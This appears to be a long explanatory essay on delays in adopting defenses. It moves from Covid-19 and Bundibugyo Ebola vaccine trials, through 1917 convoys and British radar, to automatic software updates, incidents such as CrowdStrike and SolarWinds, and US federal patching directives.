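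The companies were also lucky that the virus was so widespread. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and recorded 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, giving an efficacy of 95%. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long to record as many cases.

### Why keep the trials

When a vaccine works, waiting for trial results means more people die. Thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day in the autumn of 2020, when factories were already making a vaccine that worked. But nobody knew yet that it worked, and similar vaccines have failed. CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine also used mRNA, but its large trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only 48%.

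A vaccine can also make a disease worse. In the 1960s, researchers gave infants an experimental vaccine against RSV, a common lung virus. Among the infants who later caught the virus, 80% of those vaccinated needed hospital care, against 5% of the comparison group. Two of the vaccinated infants died. Giving a vaccine like that in a mass campaign could injure large numbers of healthy children and put parents off other vaccines for years.

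Trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,300. mRNA vaccines can in rare cases cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but doctors recognized this only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Monitoring during the rollout is therefore necessary however long the trials last.

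Parallel work can remove the gaps between trials, the wait for a factory and much of the paperwork. It can't shorten the weeks between doses, the time the body takes to respond or the time until enough unvaccinated participants fall ill. Deliberately infecting volunteers could shorten that last wait, but it would be very hard to justify for a disease as deadly as Ebola. Researchers can also do some testing before an outbreak. H1N1 vaccines needed only small trials because regulators already had decades of evidence on flu vaccines made the same way.

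### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. In its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged this target "not yet achievable in many areas". Major donors had cut their funding, and many trial networks lacked steady funding between outbreaks. African manufacturers met only 1% of the continent's demand for vaccines.

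A serious test came four months later, on May 15, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, issued its first development contracts within two weeks. CEPI's own account, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), reports that the Serum Institute of India needed 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. Volunteers got their first doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014.

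That was fast for Ebola, but Moderna had reached the same point 65 days after the coronavirus sequence came out. The later stages have also gone at about the pace of 2020. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo, from Oxford University and the Serum Institute, entered an efficacy trial on November 30, 199 days after the declaration. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 had reached that stage 198 days after the sequence came out. The starting points differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives little sign that vaccine development has become faster since Covid-19.

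Meanwhile, confirmed cases rose from about 7,200 in mid-September (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026) to 12,366 by November 29, with 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of this vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), so manufacturing is not holding it up at present. The trial offers vaccines to people who have been in contact with confirmed patients, a method called ring vaccination. Because these people are at high risk, researchers can measure efficacy with fewer participants. But delivery could easily cause the next long delay, because health workers first have to find these contacts, and Lurie and Kelland warn that contact tracing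 is far too weak to support an effective rollout.

Much of this work could have come earlier. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and it had already caused two outbreaks. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that researchers had prioritized the more common Ebola virus. If early safety trials had been done and some doses stored, an efficacy trial might have started within weeks.

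The US has scaled back its work on mRNA vaccines for future pandemics. In May 2025, HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, it began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS justified this by saying that the vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). This claim is hard to reconcile with the trial results. Protection against catching Covid-19 faded as new variants spread, but protection against severe illness lasted much better.

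The technology has advanced. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reports that the FDA refused to review Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine in 2026, reversed itself a week later and eventually approved it for people aged 50 and over. In a flu pandemic, Moderna might be able to update this vaccine much as the egg-based manufacturers updated theirs in 2009, but without waiting for eggs. Regular sales would also help keep its factories and staff ready. Moderna also has a Bundibugyo vaccine, which should join the trial in Congo soon.

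### The slowest interval

| Case | Design | Trials and approval | Manufacture and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 mRNA vaccines | 2 days | About 11 months | 69% of people in high-income countries and 3.6% in low-income ones had a full course of some Covid-19 vaccine a year after the first public dose |
| H1N1 in the US | Several weeks to prepare the vaccine virus | Approved 5 months after the first US case | Widely available 3 months after approval, about 2 months after the peak |
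| RTS,S | Created in 1987 | Decades, up to the European opinion in 2015 | 8.5 years from that opinion to routine use outside the pilots |

The slowest interval differed by case. For Covid-19 it was the trials in rich countries, and supply and delivery in the poorest. For H1N1 it was manufacturing, since regulators had approved the vaccine before the epidemic peaked. The malaria vaccine RTS,S spent longest in trials, but after the European regulator's opinion, arranging the pilots and then the wider rollout took longer than the pilots took to produce an answer. Designing the Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two days. A malaria vaccine that prevented nearly all cases could have saved much more time, because it would have needed smaller trials and probably less debate.

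## Convoys and radar: wartime delays in adopting defenses

Armed forces have unusually strong reasons to hurry, because they can count the ships and lives lost each week they delay. Yet Britain suffered heavy losses for months in 1917 before it put most merchant ships into escorted convoys, and the US Navy was slow to do the same off its own coast in 1942. Britain moved faster on radar, even though it was at peace and the bombing that radar was meant to stop had not begun.

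### British convoys in 1917

In a convoy, merchant ships sail together, protected by warships. The idea dates back to at least 1513, when a bishop quoted in the official British history, *Naval Operations, Volume 5* (Newbolt, 1931), asked for escorts for boats going to Calais. In early 1917 the British navy still used convoys for its battle fleet and troopships, but most merchant ships sailed alone. On February 1, Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, and in April it sank 226 ships of more than 500 tons.

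A convoy protects ships partly by making them harder to find. Suppose a submarine can spot a ship 10 miles away. Each ship sailing alone can then be seen along a band of sea 20 miles wide, so 20 separate ships have bands totaling 400 miles. The same ships in a group two miles across can be seen along a single band 22 miles wide, so the submarine sights them about one-eighteenth as often. When it finds the convoy, it can usually fire at only one or two ships before the rest have passed or the escorts attack. Large convoys also need fewer escorts per ship, because quadrupling the number of ships at the same spacing only doubles the perimeter to be guarded.

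#### The Admiralty's objections

In January 1917, staff at the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, advised that a larger group of ships gave a submarine a better chance of a successful attack. Officers also pointed out that a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, that many ships arriving at once would clog the ports, and that the United States, still neutral, might not let convoys assemble in its harbors. Merchant captains told Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the navy, that they could not hold formation and would rather sail alone.

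The hardest objection to answer was the shortage of destroyers, the fast warships best suited to fighting submarines. Jellicoe could find only about 20 for the outer part of the danger zone without weakening the battle fleet or the defenses of the English Channel. Many officers also thought a convoy needed nearly as many escorts as merchant ships.

The Admiralty had overestimated the number of voyages as well. Its published weekly count showed about 2,500 ships arriving and as many leaving, because it included every call by small coastal vessels. It counted them to discourage the enemy, but the figure also misled people on its own side. Commander R. G. Henderson checked with the Ministry of Shipping and found only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships a week.

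Anyone who made both mistakes would have overestimated the escorts needed by a factor of about 60. The count of voyages was about 19 times too high for the ocean trade, and one escort per ship was more than three times the six escorts per 20 ships that planners later settled on. Short crossings also needed protection, but armed trawlers could provide much of it.

The same count of 5,000 weekly movements made the danger look small. In April, submarines attacked about 33 ships a week on Atlantic routes to and from Britain, France and Scandinavia. That was 0.7% of the movements but about 13% of the 260 ocean voyages. The higher figure is probably too high, since some of the ships were foreign and some survived, but it is much closer to the risk crews faced. The Spectator (1917) complained in May that the official return counted neutral ships among the arrivals but only British ones among the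 losses, which encouraged readers to think things were "not so very bad."

#### The decision and the trials

The coal trade with France already offered better evidence. Coal ships had sailed in groups since February 7 at France's request, and 26 armed trawlers were enough to escort them. Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, cited their safety, along with rising shipping losses and America's entry into the war, when he recommended general convoys on April 26. Jellicoe approved the next day and, in a telegram published as *First Sea Lord Admiral Sir John R. Jellicoe* (1917), asked for as many American destroyers as possible.

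Historians still argue about who deserves the credit. Prime Minister David Lloyd George had raised the idea in November 1916 and again in February, and on April 25 the cabinet decided that he should investigate the Admiralty in person. Newbolt points out that the admirals decided before Lloyd George arrived. But Duff wrote his recommendation the day after the cabinet meeting, so the coming visit may well have sped up the decision.

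The first trial convoy, of 16 steamers, left Gibraltar on May 10. It averaged only 6.5 knots, but its captains kept formation well enough, and every ship arrived. The convoy met no submarine, so the trial tested seamanship more than protection. A second convoy, from Virginia, stayed in formation through fog and heavy weather after two slow ships dropped out.

A complete convoy system needed at least 70 destroyers, and it was not ready until September. By then the navy had moved 30 destroyers to its western bases and the United States had sent 36. New escorts came slowly. Jellicoe later wrote that builders delivered only one of about 20 fast trawlers promised for 1917.

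#### Losses in and out of convoy

The first three rows below come from Newbolt's figures and the last from a later British naval staff study.

| Convoyed ships | Sailings | Sunk | Share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal trade with France, March–May 1917 | 4,016 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Homeward ocean convoys, to September 30, 1917 | 1,306 | 18 | 1.4% |
| Outward ocean convoys, to September 30, 1917 | 789 | 2 | 0.3% |
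| Escorted ships in home waters during the unrestricted campaign | 83,958 | 257 | 0.3% |

Eight of the 18 homeward ships were out of convoy when submarines sank them. Submarines attacked nearly 20 convoys by the end of September, but no fully formed convoy lost more than two ships. The staff study also found that about 85% of the ships lost in home waters had been sailing alone. It's hard to compare the risks fairly, because ships sailing alone differed in speed and route from those in convoy.

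The fall in losses is difficult to explain without convoys. British losses averaged 438,000 tons a month from April to June and fell to 196,000 in September, even though more submarines were operating in the Channel and Atlantic in September than in July. Around the Fastnet, off southern Ireland, sinkings fell from 54 in April to two in September. Convoys moved some of the danger to the approaches to Ushant, off Brittany, where sinkings rose from 15 to 23 because the submarines went looking for easier targets.

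### The US coast in 1942

American destroyers were escorting convoys across the Atlantic before Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, but regular convoys along the East Coast began only in mid-May 1942. A German submarine sank the tanker *Norness* off Rhode Island on January 14, 1942, and roughly 400 ships sank in waters under US Navy protection over about the next six months. After the East Coast convoys began, the submarines found plenty of unescorted ships farther south. According to the Naval Submarine League, they sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico in May, usually with only six submarines on station at a time.

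The usual explanation for the delay is a shortage of escorts. According to HistoryNet, the Atlantic Fleet's destroyers were divided among the Newfoundland–Iceland route, the Caribbean, the South Atlantic and the protection of larger warships. American commanders also believed that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none, much as Duff had in 1916.

*Legion Magazine* argues that the Navy could have started coastal convoys in January with small ships and some local help, as Canada did when submarines moved west. On this view, having a convoy system mattered more than the quality of its escorts. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch also blame organization. They argue that the US Navy studied British equipment and tactics but did not copy Britain's central staff, which combined intelligence about submarines with control of ships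 and aircraft. The Navy created a similar organization, the Tenth Fleet, only in May 1943.

The first coastal convoys began in May, when the Navy finally had enough escorts, so their timing could reflect either the earlier shortage or institutional lag. The blackout is better evidence of lag. Lights on shore made passing ships visible at night, and turning them off required no destroyers, yet the authorities did not order a coastal blackout until April or May. The escort shortage was real, but it can't explain that delay. NDU Press (2023) likewise describes military leaders blaming organizational failings on a lack of equipment.

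### Radar and fighter control in Britain

In RAF exercises in 1934, defending fighters failed to intercept half of the "hostile" bombers that came by day. The following February, the engineer Robert Watson-Watt and his team put a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry and flew a bomber through the transmitter's beam. They picked up reflections from as far as eight miles away. DeGering (2018) recounts in *Radar Contact!* that the Air Ministry approved the first five coastal stations that year, before anyone had built a prototype station.

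The chain, called Chain Home, began a continuous watch in April 1939, just over four years after the Daventry test. DeGering counts 29 stations by then, while Bawdsey Radar (2024), a museum at the first site, counts 20 in 1939. By either count, Britain had a working national network before the war began in September.

#### From a signal to an interception

Radar could detect approaching aircraft, but getting fighters to them took several more steps. Neighboring stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places, so staff in a filter room compared the reports, removed duplicates and passed the results to operations rooms. There, plotters moved markers across a large map. Commanders chose which squadrons to send, and a controller guided the pilots by radio.

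All this had to happen quickly. A raid detected 100 miles away and flying at 200 miles an hour arrives in 30 minutes. If fighters need 20 minutes to take off and climb, that leaves 10 minutes for everything else.

Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's air defense committee, started working on interception in 1936, before the first radar station was finished. At Biggin Hill airfield, controllers imagined a line between the fighters and the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters out at the same angle from their end. The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so fighters flying at the bombers' speed meet them where the courses cross, and faster fighters get there first. The target aircraft then began changing course, which made the calculation harder. In one trial, the airfield's commander noticed an error and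 corrected it by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the work by judgment.

According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, Watson-Watt also treated reporting as part of the invention and set up a group in 1937 to develop the filter room. The RAF could build on experience from the First World War, when London's defenders had plotted telephone reports of German airships on a central map. With radar, this kind of organization received information much earlier.

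The RAF Museum's *RADAR* explains that Britain's radar stations faced out to sea, so observers had to track raids once they crossed the coast, and that operators sometimes misjudged a raid's height or size. But the system saved fighters from patrolling continuously and let a smaller air force concentrate them where they were needed. Germany also had good radar sets by 1940, but its fighter commander Adolf Galland said afterward that Britain's advantage was "radar and fighter control" and that his own side had nothing like it.

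### Opana

The US Army had an operating radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. The island's radars normally ran only from 4 to 7 a.m. because spare parts were scarce, but Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott kept theirs on to practice. At 7:02 they detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away and reported it to the information center at Fort Shafter.

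The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* recounts that the plotters had just left the center. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a pilot who had been there only once before, assumed that the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the radar operators not to worry. The operators tracked the planes until about 7:40, and the attack on the harbor began at about 7:55.

Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes an Army inquiry that held Tyler personally responsible for this assumption. DeGering calls Opana more a failure of organization than of technology, and the evidence mostly supports that. Colonel Kenneth Bergquist told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that the information center was usable but not organized or working as it should have been. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* adds that the center needed close Army-Navy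 cooperation to tell friendly aircraft from hostile, and that no fighters stood ready.

If Tyler had raised the alarm, the defenders would have had up to 50 minutes to man guns, unlock ammunition and prepare ships, which could have saved lives. But he had no reliable way to identify the aircraft. BioWatch also issued warnings without an agreed response, although its alarms were false and this one was real.

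### Why heavy losses were not enough

Heavy losses make it clear that something has to change, but not what. In 1917 they also made commanders more anxious to keep their destroyers, so escorts became harder to find just as convoys became necessary. As long as officers believed that a convoy needed many escorts, they had little reason to test a weakly escorted one, and without a test they had little reason to change their minds. The coal ships ended this impasse by giving the Admiralty results from weakly escorted convoys.

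Britain's radar developers got such results in peacetime. Their first big exercise, in September 1936, was a disaster, but they had almost three years before the war to fix the problems it revealed. Exercises alone don't guarantee that problems get fixed. In a November 1941 exercise in Hawaii, radars detected carrier aircraft 80 miles out, but the information center was still not properly organized a month later. Britain had given one fighter command the whole job of interception, while in Hawaii interception depended on services that had not settled how to work together.

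These cases make the right choice look more obvious than it was. Newbolt notes that senior officers in September 1917 still saw convoys as one measure among many. He adds that older convoys had protected fleets that sailed perhaps twice a year against surface attack, while those of 1917 had to protect a constant flow of ships against underwater attack. The Admiralty also eventually ordered thousands of private owners to cooperate, which most peacetime organizations cannot do.

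Historians also tend to study famous failures. Doughty, in *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes*, notes that all five of Cohen and Gooch's cases were well known. Sloan (2019) discusses their work alongside separate research on how armed forces innovate and learn. This is a useful check because poor organization may be just as common in campaigns that ended well. On August 15, 1940, British radar operators estimated a northern raid at about 30 aircraft when it had well over 100. The defenders still beat it back, so few people remember the mistake.

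## Automatic updates and cloud services

A software maker can protect millions of computers without their owners doing anything, whereas the British Admiralty got thousands of shipowners to join convoys by ordering them to. The maker can send updates that install themselves, or run the software on its own machines and let customers use it over the internet, as cloud services do. Either way, the customer no longer has to prioritize the patch, approve it and find a maintenance window. But the maker can also break all those computers at once or let an attacker into them.

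### How a staged automatic update works

A careful maker releases an update in steps:

1. It tests the update and signs it with a private key. Each customer's machine holds the matching public key and rejects a file whose signature doesn't fit, so nobody can alter the update on its way.
2. It sends the update to its own staff, then to a small share of customers' machines.
3. It watches those machines for crashes and for silence, since a machine that can't start can't report a problem.
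4. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, it releases the update to larger groups, pausing after each.
5. If something does go wrong, it stops the release and returns the affected machines to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 37% chance of showing no crashes, while a group of 3,000 has a 5% chance. The first group also has to be varied, because a fault that affects only one version of Windows won't show up on machines that run another.

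*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) describes how Google controlled the pace of updates to its Chrome browser. Chrome checked for updates every five hours, and Google's servers offered a new one only with a certain probability, which Google set for each release. If the probability is 1% per check, a computer that is always on has about a 5% chance of getting the update on the first day and 29% in the first week. At 10% per check, the first-day chance is 40%. Chrome installed the update in the background and started using it when the user next restarted the browser.

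### How much time automatic updates save

Duebendorfer and Frei used the logs of Google's web servers, which record the version of each visiting browser. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), used reports from security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to follow 1,593 flaws in ten programs over five years. Four browsers appear in both studies:

| Browser | Installing an update in early 2009 | Active users on the newest version after 21 days | Median time to patch half of vulnerable computers | Patches that reached 90% of computers |
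|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatic | 97% | 15 days | 93% |
| Firefox | One click | 85% | 36 days | 39% |
| Safari | Through Apple's updater | 53% | 123 days | 23% |
| Opera | About ten decisions, as for a new installation | 24% | 228 days | None |

The two studies rank the browsers in the same order, although they used different data. Some of the gap may come from the users, since people who tried a new browser in 2009 were probably keener on technology than most. Safari 3.2.1, which reached only 33% of users in three weeks, had the added problem of requiring a recent version of Apple's operating system.

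Duebendorfer and Frei found 97% of Chrome users up to date after three weeks, but Nappa and colleagues found that a typical Chrome patch took 246 days to reach 90% of computers. The first figure covers only browsers that someone was using to visit Google, while the second covers every installed copy, including forgotten ones. A forgotten copy is less dangerous than one in daily use, but Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers can sometimes get an old program to open a harmful file even when the user also has a newer version.

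Automation alone explains only part of Chrome's lead. Across the ten programs, versions with silent updates took a median of 27 days to reach half of vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for versions that users updated by hand. Computers with security-analysis tools took only 18 days, though there were just 369 of them. Automatic updates therefore help most with people who would otherwise not update. Turning updates on by default can have a much larger effect than those medians suggest. Nappa and colleagues cite earlier research on Windows Update in which the share of fully patched users rose from under 5% to 90% after Microsoft made automatic updates the default. That research excluded computers whose owners had turned the service off.

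Browser studies this detailed are now old, but Qualys's recent records show a similar gap between companies' laptops and their routers.

### When the provider runs the software

A provider that hosts a program for all its customers has one set of machines to patch, usually running very few versions. It can move traffic to patched machines while it restarts the others, so customers may not notice any downtime. It can also block an attack at the shared entrance to the service before the patch is ready, and search every customer's records for signs of a break-in. Duebendorfer and Frei pointed out that users of web applications had already accepted this arrangement. Most such applications didn't show a version number. Providers can change settings the same way, as Google did with multi-factor authentication.

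#### SharePoint in July 2025

Customers can run SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. Researchers demonstrated an attack on the self-hosted version at a hacking contest in May 2025, and Microsoft released patches on July 8. Mass attacks began on July 18. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that a scan of more than 23,000 servers found over 400 compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* reports at least 145 victim organizations in 41 countries.

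Eye Security first thought the attackers were using a flaw that had no patch. On July 29 it corrected this, saying that the attacks it had seen used flaws patched on July 8 and that servers with those patches should have been immune. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), however, describes attacks on flaws that the July patches had only partly fixed. If Eye Security is right, customers had ten days to install the patches. That is about the median time organizations take to fix a known exploited flaw on one machine, so many victims may have been no slower than usual.

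Microsoft then released stronger patches, the last on July 21. Because attackers might already have copied the servers' cryptographic keys, as with Heartbleed, customers who ran their own servers also had to replace the keys and restart the web server software. SharePoint Online customers did not have to do any of this, and SMU (2025), a university in Texas, simply told its staff that their documents were safe.

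Microsoft says that the flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, but does not explain why. It may have fixed the hosted version early, or that version may never have contained the flaws. The case is therefore good evidence that hosting saves customers work, but weaker evidence that Microsoft patches its own servers faster.

Customers who rent a machine from a cloud company, rather than the software, still have to patch the software themselves. Censys (2025) found 9,665 SharePoint servers on the public internet in early August, about 47% of them on Microsoft's networks. Most of the servers on Microsoft's networks probably belonged to customers who rented the machine but ran SharePoint themselves.

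In April 2026, Microsoft patched another SharePoint flaw, which attackers were already using. The number of unpatched servers on the internet afterward fell from about 1,745 to 1,370 in a week, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That implies a half-life of 20 days. SC Media's *Actively exploited SharePoint spoofing bug continues to threaten over 1,300 instances* reports that owners had fixed fewer than 200, which would imply a half-life of more than five weeks.

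#### Partial moves and shared risks

Many organizations use a hosted service and keep some of their own servers connected to it. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain unpatched against critical hybrid flaw* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's email software that let an attacker who controlled a company's own server gain more access to its cloud service. A company that was slow to patch its own server could therefore endanger the cloud service that Microsoft maintained.

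Hosting also exposes many customers to one company's mistakes. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read hosted email at 22 organizations, including US government departments. The customers could not have stopped them by installing a patch. The provider's security staff are still likely to be better than most organizations' own, but customers have little means of checking.

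### Several companies in one chain: Android

Google develops Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, but it can't send every fix straight to them. A fix for the system's core or for the software that controls a chip passes through several companies:

1. Google or the chipmaker writes the fix.
2. The phone's manufacturer adds it to its own modified version of Android and tests it on each model.
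3. Some mobile carriers run their own tests.
4. The manufacturer releases the update in stages, and the owner restarts the phone.

Each company has its own schedule, and a manufacturer earns little from updating a phone it has already sold. Nappa and colleagues cite a median of 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in Android's core and device software. Google reported that about half of the Android devices in use at the end of 2016 had received no security update that year.

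Google security researchers found five flaws in Arm's Mali graphics chips in 2022. Arm had fixed them by August, but in November all of the researchers' test phones with Mali chips were still vulnerable, including those made by Google. Google delivers fixes to the Chrome browser on the same phones through its app store, so those fixes don't have to wait for any manufacturer.

Google has tried to speed up Android updates. Since 2017, Android has kept the general system more separate from the code for each chip, so manufacturers have less to adapt. Since 2019, Google has also been able to update some parts of the system directly. Updates to chip software still depend on the manufacturer, so fixes for some of the most serious flaws remain slow.

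### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon also downloads detection rules, which describe suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company did not release these rules in stages because they were meant to keep up with new attacks.

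At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two new rules for its Falcon security software. The rules used a format with 21 fields that CrowdStrike had introduced in February, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. Nobody had noticed because every earlier rule accepted anything in field 21, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read it and went past the end of its list of values. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

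According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the automated tests had missed the mistake because they also accepted anything in field 21. The program that checked new rules was designed on the assumption that all 21 values existed. Because CrowdStrike trusted that check and four earlier releases in the same format had worked, it sent the new rules to customers without first running them in Falcon.

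CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling more than 1,000 flights a day on July 22.

The rollback protected computers that had not yet received the file. Most of those that had crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in safe mode, delete the file and restart it. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* quotes a worker at a New York hedge fund who needed 10 to 15 minutes per reboot and had fixed 50 computers by Friday afternoon. The team had thousands to fix. Encrypted computers could also require a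 recovery key, which some companies had lost or stored on another crashed computer. At 10 to 15 minutes each, fixing 8.5 million computers would take 1.4 to 2.1 million hours of work. By July 29, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to accept them. If it had sent the file to 1% of these computers and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed only about 85,000. Dumitraș (2015), Nappa's co-author, describes a conflict between closing the exposure window quickly and not breaking customers' systems. Releasing in stages resolves much of that conflict with little delay, since even a two-day release is short compared with the weeks that organizations usually take to finish patching. Detection rules respond to attacks already under way, so a few hours is a more sensible limit for them.

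### The SolarWinds compromise

Releasing updates in stages helps protect against accidents, but a patient attacker can get past this safeguard. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. They reached the system that builds Orion from its source code and made it insert a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. The signature confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that the code was free of tampering.

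SolarWinds distributed the tampered updates from March to June 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The hidden code waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers and crashed nothing, so a small first group of customers would have reported no trouble. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating its own break-in.

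Delaying all updates would be a mistake. Customers would have had to wait about nine months to avoid the March version, leaving every other flaw in Orion open for longer than most attackers need. Other measures were more promising. Customers whose firewalls kept Orion from contacting the internet were safe from the hidden code, because the attackers couldn't reach it. A software maker can also build each update on two separate systems and compare the results, so that an attacker has to tamper with both.

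### Systems that automatic updates cannot reach

Some factories and military sites keep their networks off the internet, so staff have to carry updates in by hand. Owners of certified equipment may need to show that it is still safe after a change. Unsupported systems receive no updates. Microsoft's July 2025 patches, for instance, covered SharePoint 2016 and later, although the flaws also affected the 2010 and 2013 versions. A company whose custom program depends on an old version will often turn off automatic updates, even if a patch is available. Many companies also send Windows updates through an internal server, so the company decides when to release them.

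There seems to be no good count of all these systems. Even Chrome's automatic updates had not reached about 3% of its active users after three weeks, partly because some internet cafes ran the browser from fixed copies that returned to the old version at every restart. On organizations' machines, 9% of known exploited flaws were still unfixed after a year. That figure probably includes some machines that could have updated automatically if their owners had allowed it, and it omits unreachable systems that never appear in a scanner's data.

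Automatic updates miss a larger share of specialized equipment and old web software than of ordinary office computers, judging by Claroty's figure of 14% for unsupported medical devices and Modat's 79% for unsupported PHP services, though Modat's figure is probably an overcount. A reasonable guess is that automatic updates can't reach several percent of ordinary office computers and anywhere from a seventh to more than half of the systems in groups like these. Moving a customized or unsupported system to a hosted service would solve the problem, but the owner usually has to replace the old system first.

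## Legal deadlines and mandates

When updates aren't automatic, someone has to decide to install them, and a mandate can force that decision. It sets a deadline, makes a particular person responsible and requires progress reports. It also gives that person a reason to ask for money and downtime.

A penalty changes the calculation for an owner who would rather wait. Waiting then costs about

p × B + q × F,

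where p is the added chance of a break-in, B its cost to the owner, q the chance that someone notices the missed deadline and F the penalty. Suppose patching now means $100,000 of downtime, while waiting for a planned shutdown adds a 0.5% chance of a $10 million break-in. The expected loss from waiting is $50,000, so the owner waits. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine adds another $100,000, and the owner patches. If nobody checks, the fine adds nothing.

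### The first US directives

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, can order civilian agencies to fix security problems by issuing a binding operational directive (BOD). BOD 15-01, from May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that DHS found by scanning their internet-facing systems. They had no government-wide deadline before that. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives the results:

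| Year beginning May 21 | Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

According to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*, Chris Krebs, then CISA's director, credited the directive with cutting the average patching time from 149 days to 20, but there was no comparison group. DHS also sent agencies weekly reports of their own flaws, which may have helped even without a deadline, as the Heartbleed emails did. The earliest scans probably also found flaws that had been open for years, which would raise the starting average.

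DHS blamed the poor results in the fourth year on a 35-day government shutdown, but the shutdown explains only part of the drop. Flaws found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it would make up about 18% of a year's total if they arrived evenly. Even if agencies had missed the deadline for all of them, the on-time rate would have fallen from 85% to about 70%, but it fell to 61%.

Agencies' record looks worse when each agency is given equal weight. In fiscal 2018, only 52% of agencies fixed their high and critical flaws on time, against a goal of 80%, according to MeriTalk. DHS then lowered the goal to 70%.

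A deadline doesn't give agencies the staff or equipment they need to meet it. In September 2016, BOD 16-02 gave agencies 45 days to secure firewalls and other network devices against newly revealed hacking tools. After six months, agencies had fixed only about half of the affected devices, and they finished in October 2018, roughly two years late. GAO reports that agencies had to replace many devices that the makers no longer supported, including some that were essential to their work.

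BOD 18-01, issued in October 2017, required agencies to encrypt all their public websites and adopt DMARC, a setting that specifies how other mail servers should handle messages that falsely claim to come from an agency. Fewer than a fifth of federal domains used DMARC when the directive came out. By the deadline a year later, about three quarters had its strictest setting, which is to reject such messages. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC setting, so agencies couldn't easily claim to have finished when they hadn't. By contrast, CISA relied on agencies' own reports for three of the five directives that GAO examined.

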